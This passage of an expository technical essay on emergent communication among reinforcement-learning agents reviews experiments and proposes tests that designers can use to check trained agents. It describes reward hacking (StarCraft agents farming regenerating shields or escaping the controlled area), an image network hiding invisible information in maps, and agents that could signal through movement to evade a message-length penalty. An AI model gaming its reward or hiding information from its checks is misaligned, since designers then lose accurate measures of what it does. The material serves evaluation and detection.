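Penalizing length too early seems much less risky for a pretrained speaker. Its descriptions often work from the start, so Vaduguru and colleagues could include length in the comparisons without a delay like the one in *LazImpa*. Speakers who already know a language can still get stuck, as the people with reversed names did, but the code they keep using works.

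None of these experiments tested a reward that shrinks as the listener takes longer to answer. Kanwal and colleagues' clock ran only while a name was being sent, and Vaduguru and colleagues recorded response times without rewarding them. In the drone task, people acted on more than a quarter of the alerts before the voice finished speaking, much as the listener in the sketching game learned to answer after the first few strokes. But people in the drone task also had a problem on the screen as a reason to hurry, and they could often read the critical number themselves.

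## Unintended strategies and the tests that reveal them

A high reward shows only that the agents found some way to earn it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term reward hacking for cases where an agent finds an effective but unintended way to get reward. The paper collects 26 surprising cases from across machine learning, including two from the same set of battles in the video game StarCraft II.

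In one of these, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some shields regenerate, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. The reward encouraged the wrong behavior and needs to be replaced. In the other, researchers trained agents without such intermediate rewards, and the agents learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought well. The reward for winning was sound, but the environment had a loophole and needs to be changed. Dharna and colleagues point out, though, that the boundary between flawed rewards and loopholes is fuzzy because reward and environment together define the task.

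Bad results can also come from a failure to learn, which can be mistaken for reward hacking. To tell the two apart, a designer can compare the reward the agents earned with what the intended behaviour would have earned. In the seven-input game with a penalty of 0.2 per symbol, a perfect code earns more than twice as much as silence, so a silent pair has failed to learn. With a penalty of 0.6, a perfect code earns 0.46 per round, but abandoning the four rarest inputs earns 0.51, so a pair that abandons them has found a strategy with a higher reward than the intended one.

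The intended code and the unwanted one often earn the same or nearly the same reward. The reward then does little to favor either, so the outcome depends on which one training reaches first.

### Messages that work on random noise

Dharna and colleagues retell a case that resembles a reconstruction game. One image network turned aerial photographs into maps, and another turned the maps back into photographs. The first network learned to encode details of the photograph in the map as a faint pattern that people couldn't see. The second could then restore black dots on a white roof, although the map showed only plain grey there. The pair succeeded at rebuilding the photographs, but the maps contained more information than they appeared to.

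Emergent languages can be misleading in a similar way. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni introduced a two-image game in 2016, hoping that symbols would come to stand for concepts such as beavers. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt the game with 463 concepts and 100 available symbols. The agents received each photograph as a list of 4,096 numbers from a network already trained to classify images.

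In the basic version, both agents saw the same two photographs, so they could win by referring to any detail that distinguished one photograph from the other. Lazaridou and colleagues had already tried to prevent this by showing the listener different photographs of the same two concepts. The speaker might see one beaver and the listener another, which should make incidental details useless.

Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents on each version of the game, then tested them on both versions and on random numbers in place of photographs. Guessing would be right half the time.

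| Training game | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents could win on random noise, which depicts no objects, so they did not need concepts to succeed. Training them with different photographs helped somewhat, but they still won 87% of the noise rounds.

The agents' internal representations also came to match the photographs less closely. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar each pair of images was in each network's representations, then correlated these similarities between networks. In successful runs of the basic game, the correlation was 0.98 between speaker and listener, but only 0.33 between either agent and the image data. Two photographs of avocados went from a similarity of 0.82 in the image data to −0.27 in the speaker's network. A cabin in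 a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

Bouchacourt and Baroni's conclusion that the agents had not extracted any concept-level information is too strong for the agents trained on different photographs. The speaker and listener in that test had no photograph in common but were right 83% of the time, so their symbols must have reflected something that photographs of the same concept share. The noise test shows what agents can do in the easier case where they have every detail in common. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) also cautions that studies with a fixed, pretrained image network show how the language relates to the input, not to the agents' own perception of it.

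Another test swapped the target and the distractor. The speaker's most likely symbol changed for more than 99% of 1,000 noise pairs, which Bouchacourt and Baroni take as a sign that it was comparing the two inputs instead of naming the target. But a speaker that used all 100 symbols evenly as names would also change its symbol about 99% of the time. A better test would keep the target and replace only the distractor, which would often change the symbol if the speaker were comparing the inputs but not if it were naming the target.

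### Describing only some of the features

When the distractors are random, a speaker can leave out much of the information about the target with little loss of accuracy. *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not* (Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with targets that had five features of four values each. The speaker had 1,100 symbols, enough to give each of the 1,024 possible targets its own. It used about 50 of them for 1,005 targets, and the listener still picked the right object over a single distractor 98.6% of the time.

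A speaker that names three of the five features exactly already wins about 99.2% of rounds, so describing the other two would add less than one percentage point.

To find out which features the messages described, Dessí and colleagues measured mutual information, the amount by which knowing the message reduces uncertainty about a feature:

$$I(m; v_i) = H(v_i) - H(v_i \mid m)$$

$H(v_i)$ is the uncertainty about feature $i$ before the message, and $H(v_i \mid m)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the information the message carries about that feature, which here is at most 2 bits. In each run, the messages carried more information about three of the five features than about the other two, but which three varied arbitrarily between runs. The average over about 1,000 runs was therefore close to 0.6 bits for every feature, which made it look as if the speakers described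 all five vaguely.

The researchers then made one feature less useful by giving it the same value in three quarters of the objects. Speakers almost ignored it (0.07 bits), and the average for the other features rose to about 0.8 bits. Accuracy hardly changed, at 98.5%. Changing how common the values are can influence which features the agents describe, but it doesn't make them describe every feature. The designer would need distractors that differ from the target in only one feature, so that leaving any feature out sometimes loses a round.

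### Codes that list objects

A speaker can also identify the target completely without having a word for any of its features. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four styles and four shapes. Only the speaker saw the object, and only the listener knew which two attributes the listener had to report. In each of two rounds, the listener sent one symbol and the speaker answered with one. Both agents earned 1 if the listener got both attributes right and lost 10 otherwise. The researchers chose these values because they made training converge quickly.

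When each agent had 64 symbols, the speaker mostly ignored the questions. It used its two answers to send a pair of symbols that identified the whole object, and the listener looked up the attributes it needed. There are 4,096 such pairs, more than enough for 64 objects. The agents got both attributes right every time on the objects they had trained on, but only 25.6% of the time on new combinations of attributes. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time.

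Kottur and colleagues then gave the listener three symbols, one for each attribute, and the speaker 12, one for each value, but the agents still didn't use them that way. The listener used its first symbol to indicate which pair of attributes it needed, and its second was redundant. The meaning of the speaker's second symbol depended on its first, so no symbol stood for "blue" or "square" by itself. Accuracy in training was again perfect.

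Cutting the speaker to four symbols and erasing its memory between questions finally worked. Two answers now allowed only 16 combinations, too few to give each of the 64 objects its own, so the speaker had to respond to the questions. Without memory, it also couldn't give a symbol one meaning in the first answer and another in the second. It learned to use the same symbol for blue whenever the listener asked about colour, and accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4%.

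The percentages match 20 and then 58 correct answers out of 78, which would mean six questions about each of 13 new objects. So the test was small, but the improvement is large enough to take seriously. The experiment can't separate the effect of fewer symbols from the effect of losing memory, because the researchers made both changes together.

All three settings used the same reward, and the agents earned the maximum in each, so only the test on new objects distinguished the codes. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) uses a different method, in which agents pass their language from one generation to the next. It also finds that highly compositional languages do better on objects held out of training.

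However, limiting the number of symbols can backfire. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017), agents moved around a flat world and told each other where to go or look. Each utterance reduced their reward. The agents had so few instructions to give that each could have had its own symbol, and the researchers wanted to discourage such a code. When they lowered the maximum below 20 symbols, training got stuck on a code that confused different concepts, and the agents failed to learn a better code that was available.

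Mordatch and Abbeel instead kept the limit at 20 and added a mild penalty for using a large vocabulary. The agents then developed separate symbols for actions, places and other agents, and combined them. The researchers credit both the penalty and the variety of tasks. When there was only one place to go, for example, the agents developed no word for it.

Mordatch and Abbeel's agents also kept communicating when the symbol channel was closed. They pointed, guided one another or pushed a partner into position. The researchers were interested in this behaviour, but in a game that penalises long messages it would be a loophole that let agents avoid the penalty by signalling through movement. A count of their symbols would then underestimate how much they communicated.

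### Success without shared meanings

Agents can even coordinate perfectly while using the same signals in opposite ways. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), agents took turns as speaker and listener. The speaker saw a red or green state but not what the listener did. The listener opened or closed a switch without seeing the state. Both learned only whether they had earned 1 or −1, and neither knew which action was right for which state.

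Suppose the correct action is to open for red and close for green. Two agents could settle on the following habits, with "ba" and "du" as made-up signals.

| Agent | Says for red | Says for green | Opens on hearing | Closes on hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ba | du | du | ba |
| B | du | ba | ba | du |

When A sees red, it says "ba" and B correctly opens the switch. When B sees red, it says "du" and A correctly opens the switch. Both green cases work too. But if A heard its own "ba", it would close the switch, which is wrong for red.

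Kondylidis and colleagues tested whether the speaker would have taken the same action as the listener if it had heard its own signal. Over 1,000 repetitions of the experiment, pairs ended with a perfect average reward of 1.00, but the two actions matched in only 49% of rounds. In about 40% of the repetitions the actions almost always matched, and in another 40% they almost never did.

Adding a third agent exposed the problem. The average reward dropped, and after another 10,000 rounds it had recovered only to 0.80. The new agent couldn't learn one response to "ba" that suited both A and B, because they used it for different states.

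Three agents that all met each other from the start nearly always avoided the problem, with an average reward of 0.99 and matching actions in 98% of rounds. If a third agent responds correctly to both A and B, then A and B must use each signal for the same state. B also responds correctly to A's signals, so it would respond correctly to its own. This argument fails if some agents never meet. When two of the agents could interact only with the third, the three agents again earned an average reward of 0.99, but the actions matched only half the time.

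Most referential games have fixed roles, so a speaker never has to respond to the kind of message it sends, and this mismatch can't arise in the same form. The mismatch matters for agents that take turns, and for designers who assume that two agents understand each other because they succeed together.

### Success with only one partner

In cross-play, researchers pair a speaker with a listener from a different training run. The new pair can also fail simply because codes are arbitrary, so two pairs trained separately will usually have different ones, even if both codes are perfect.

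In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) tried to make separately trained agents arrive at compatible codes. The speakers signalled one of ten meanings by moving simulated limbs. Some meanings were more common than others, and movements took energy. In principle, every speaker should use the movement that takes the least energy for the most common meaning, the next least for the second most common, and so on. An agent that had not trained with the speaker could then work out the code from the energy used.

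Pairs communicated almost perfectly with their training partners but poorly in cross-play. The researchers then trained an outside observer to interpret many speakers and tested it on speakers it had never seen. When all the agents received only the energy of each movement, the observer was right about 34% of the time, no better than always naming the most common meaning. When the speakers had first practised saving energy and the original pairs had seen complete movements, an observer that received only the energy was right about 61% of the time.

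Bullard and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the large number of reasonably good but suboptimal codes. Once a pair of agents has learned such a code, improving it may require changing the movements for several meanings at once. The reward favoured the intended ordering, so the failure is mainly one of learning.

A further problem with a length cost, even with perfect learning, is that frequency would determine how long each message should be but not which symbols it contains.

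### Messages that change nothing

In the cases so far, successful listeners at least used the messages they received. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found agents that ignored information in their partners' messages. In each round, two agents saw a new table listing each agent's payoff for every combination of actions, exchanged messages, and then each chose an action.

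The messages were related to the action the sender was about to take, so the agents appeared to be announcing their plans. This is positive signalling, which Eccles and colleagues tried to encourage with their extra loss. To test whether the signalling had any purpose, Lowe and colleagues trained other agents but replaced their messages with random ones before delivery. The next table shows the mutual information between an agent's original message and its own action, in games with two actions per agent.

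| Training condition | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Normal messages | 0.202 |
| Random replacements delivered | 0.198 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 |

The relationship was just as strong when no partner could receive the real messages, so the messages' usefulness can't have caused it. It arose because each agent used the same network layers to choose its action and its message. Those layers learned to separate situations that called for different actions, and the messages reflected that separation as a side effect. The relationship nearly disappeared when separate networks chose the messages and actions.

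A speaker's network produces different internal activity for different targets, so even an untrained speaker may send certain symbols more often for certain targets. A correlation between message and target therefore doesn't show that the listener has learned anything from the messages.

Intervening on the message can settle this. The designer keeps the target and candidates fixed, gives the listener each possible message in turn, and records how its answers change. For a round with candidates $x$, the influence of the message is

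$$I_x = \sum_m p(m) \sum_a \pi(a \mid x, m)\,\log \frac{\pi(a \mid x, m)}{\sum_{m'} p(m')\,\pi(a \mid x, m')}$$

Here $p(m)$ is the probability of message $m$, and $\pi(a \mid x, m)$ is the probability that the listener gives answer $a$ after reading it. Suppose there are two equally likely messages and two candidates. A listener that picks the left candidate 90% of the time after one message and 10% of the time after the other has an influence of 0.37. If it picks the left candidate 70% of the time after both messages, the influence is zero, however strongly the messages depend on the target.

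When Lowe and colleagues used a measure of this kind, the result was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of games with two actions per agent and 99.9% of those with eight, which means that changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent. (The published minimum for four messages is 1.386, the natural logarithm of four, rather than zero, so only the distance above it is informative.) They also trained classifiers to predict an agent's action and found that the agent's message added little information beyond the payoff tables.

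The round should stay fixed during the intervention. In a discrimination game, a listener that interprets "red" correctly picks the red object, whether it is on the left or the right. Averaged over rounds, it picks each side half the time when it receives "red", so a simple correlation between message and chosen side would not detect that the listener uses the message, even if it were always right.

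Switching the channel off after training is less reliable. The listener may never have seen a blank message, so its performance can drop even if the real messages contained nothing useful. Giving it a real message from another round mostly avoids this problem. If accuracy falls, the listener was relying on the message originally sent in that round. This comparison also tests whether the message's influence is helpful, which $I_x$ doesn't measure, since a listener can respond strongly to a message and still be wrong.

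Lowe and colleagues consider success an adequate measure of communication in referential games, where the agents can only send messages and respond to them. This is reasonable if the designer compares success with the best guess available without a message. In the seven-input game, for example, a pair that isn't communicating can still be right 39% of the time.

### Checking a trained pair

When the reward decays over time, the designer can start by training agents at several decay rates and plotting their accuracy against the step at which they answer. In the earlier example, the listener's confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99, which gives the following points when only correct answers earn a reward.

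| Decay per step | Best step to answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 3 | 99% |
| 0.85 | 2 | 95% |
| 0.70 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.60 | 0 | 50% |

These results assume perfect learning, and real agents may do worse. Suppose a pair trained with a decay of 0.85 always answers at step 2 and is right 75% of the time, while a pair trained with 0.70 answers at step 1 and is right 80% of the time. The slower pair would get more reward at any decay rate by copying the faster one, so its low accuracy is a failure to learn, and a milder decay might not help. If neither pair is both faster and more accurate, the difference may reflect what each reward favors. The plot should also show common and rare targets separately, to reveal any rare ones that the agents have abandoned.

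Next, the designer can make the listener answer the same targets after zero symbols, one symbol, two symbols and so on. If accuracy doesn't improve between zero symbols and the listener's usual stopping point, that suggests the immediate-guess trap. If accuracy keeps rising beyond that point, the listener is giving up correct answers for speed, and the designer can calculate whether the reward justifies this tradeoff. If accuracy levels off or falls, the later symbols may contain nothing useful, or the listener may never have learned to read them, as in the sketching game when short rounds won by default. Training a new listener on complete messages from the unchanged speaker can help distinguish between these two explanations.

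The designer can then replace a message with one from another round to see whether the listener uses what it receives. Changing one feature of the target while keeping the others shows whether the speaker mentions that feature. Testing new combinations of familiar features can expose a code that has a separate message for each object, and success on random noise can expose one that doesn't depend on concepts. Each test checks only one property. A code for quick coordination between two machines might not need human-like concepts, so success on noise wouldn't be a defect in it.

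A partner-swap test should have two stages. In the first, the designer pairs each speaker with listeners from other runs and measures accuracy without further training. Low accuracy usually means only that the conventions differ. In the second, a new listener learns from the unchanged speaker, and the designer records how many rounds it needs and how accurate it becomes on new targets. If the listener learns quickly and succeeds on new targets, that is good evidence that the code has a usable structure. If the agents take turns, the designer should also add a third partner that interacts with both.

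### Counting the failed runs

All these checks can mislead if the designer applies them only to successful pairs. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained 100 pairs on each version of their game and counted a run as successful if it reached 80% of the maximum reward on validation rounds. Of these, 96 runs succeeded with the same photographs but only 19 with different photographs.

The accuracy figures for both versions come from the best run, so they don't show this difference. With different photographs, someone who trained a single pair would have had about one chance in five of reaching the 80% threshold, so the repair made training harder than the 83% accuracy alone would suggest. Bouchacourt and Baroni report the number of successful runs in footnotes.

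Selecting only successful runs can also hide the problem that a reward causes. Chaabouni and colleagues averaged only runs that passed a 99% threshold, and no pair that had abandoned its rare inputs could pass it. Their averages therefore can't show how often a length penalty had that effect. The omitted runs matter most at high penalties, where fewer runs succeeded.

Researchers can reasonably study successful runs separately, since a pair without a working code has no language to analyse. They should then report the number of failures alongside the result, as well as the threshold for success and the number of settings they tried. If they choose the best of many settings, they should train new pairs with it before reporting its success rate, because the best result in a large search may be partly due to luck.

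A small number of runs is weak evidence of reliability, even if they all succeed. If a method fails 40% of the time, six runs will all succeed about 5% of the time. With 20 runs, that chance falls to about 1 in 27,000.

Averages over many runs can show behaviour that no individual pair of agents has. Dessí and colleagues' speakers appeared to give five features equal attention only because different runs favoured different features. In Kondylidis and colleagues' experiment, an average match of 49% came mostly from pairs that either always shared their meanings or never did. Plotting each run as a separate point would reveal both patterns.
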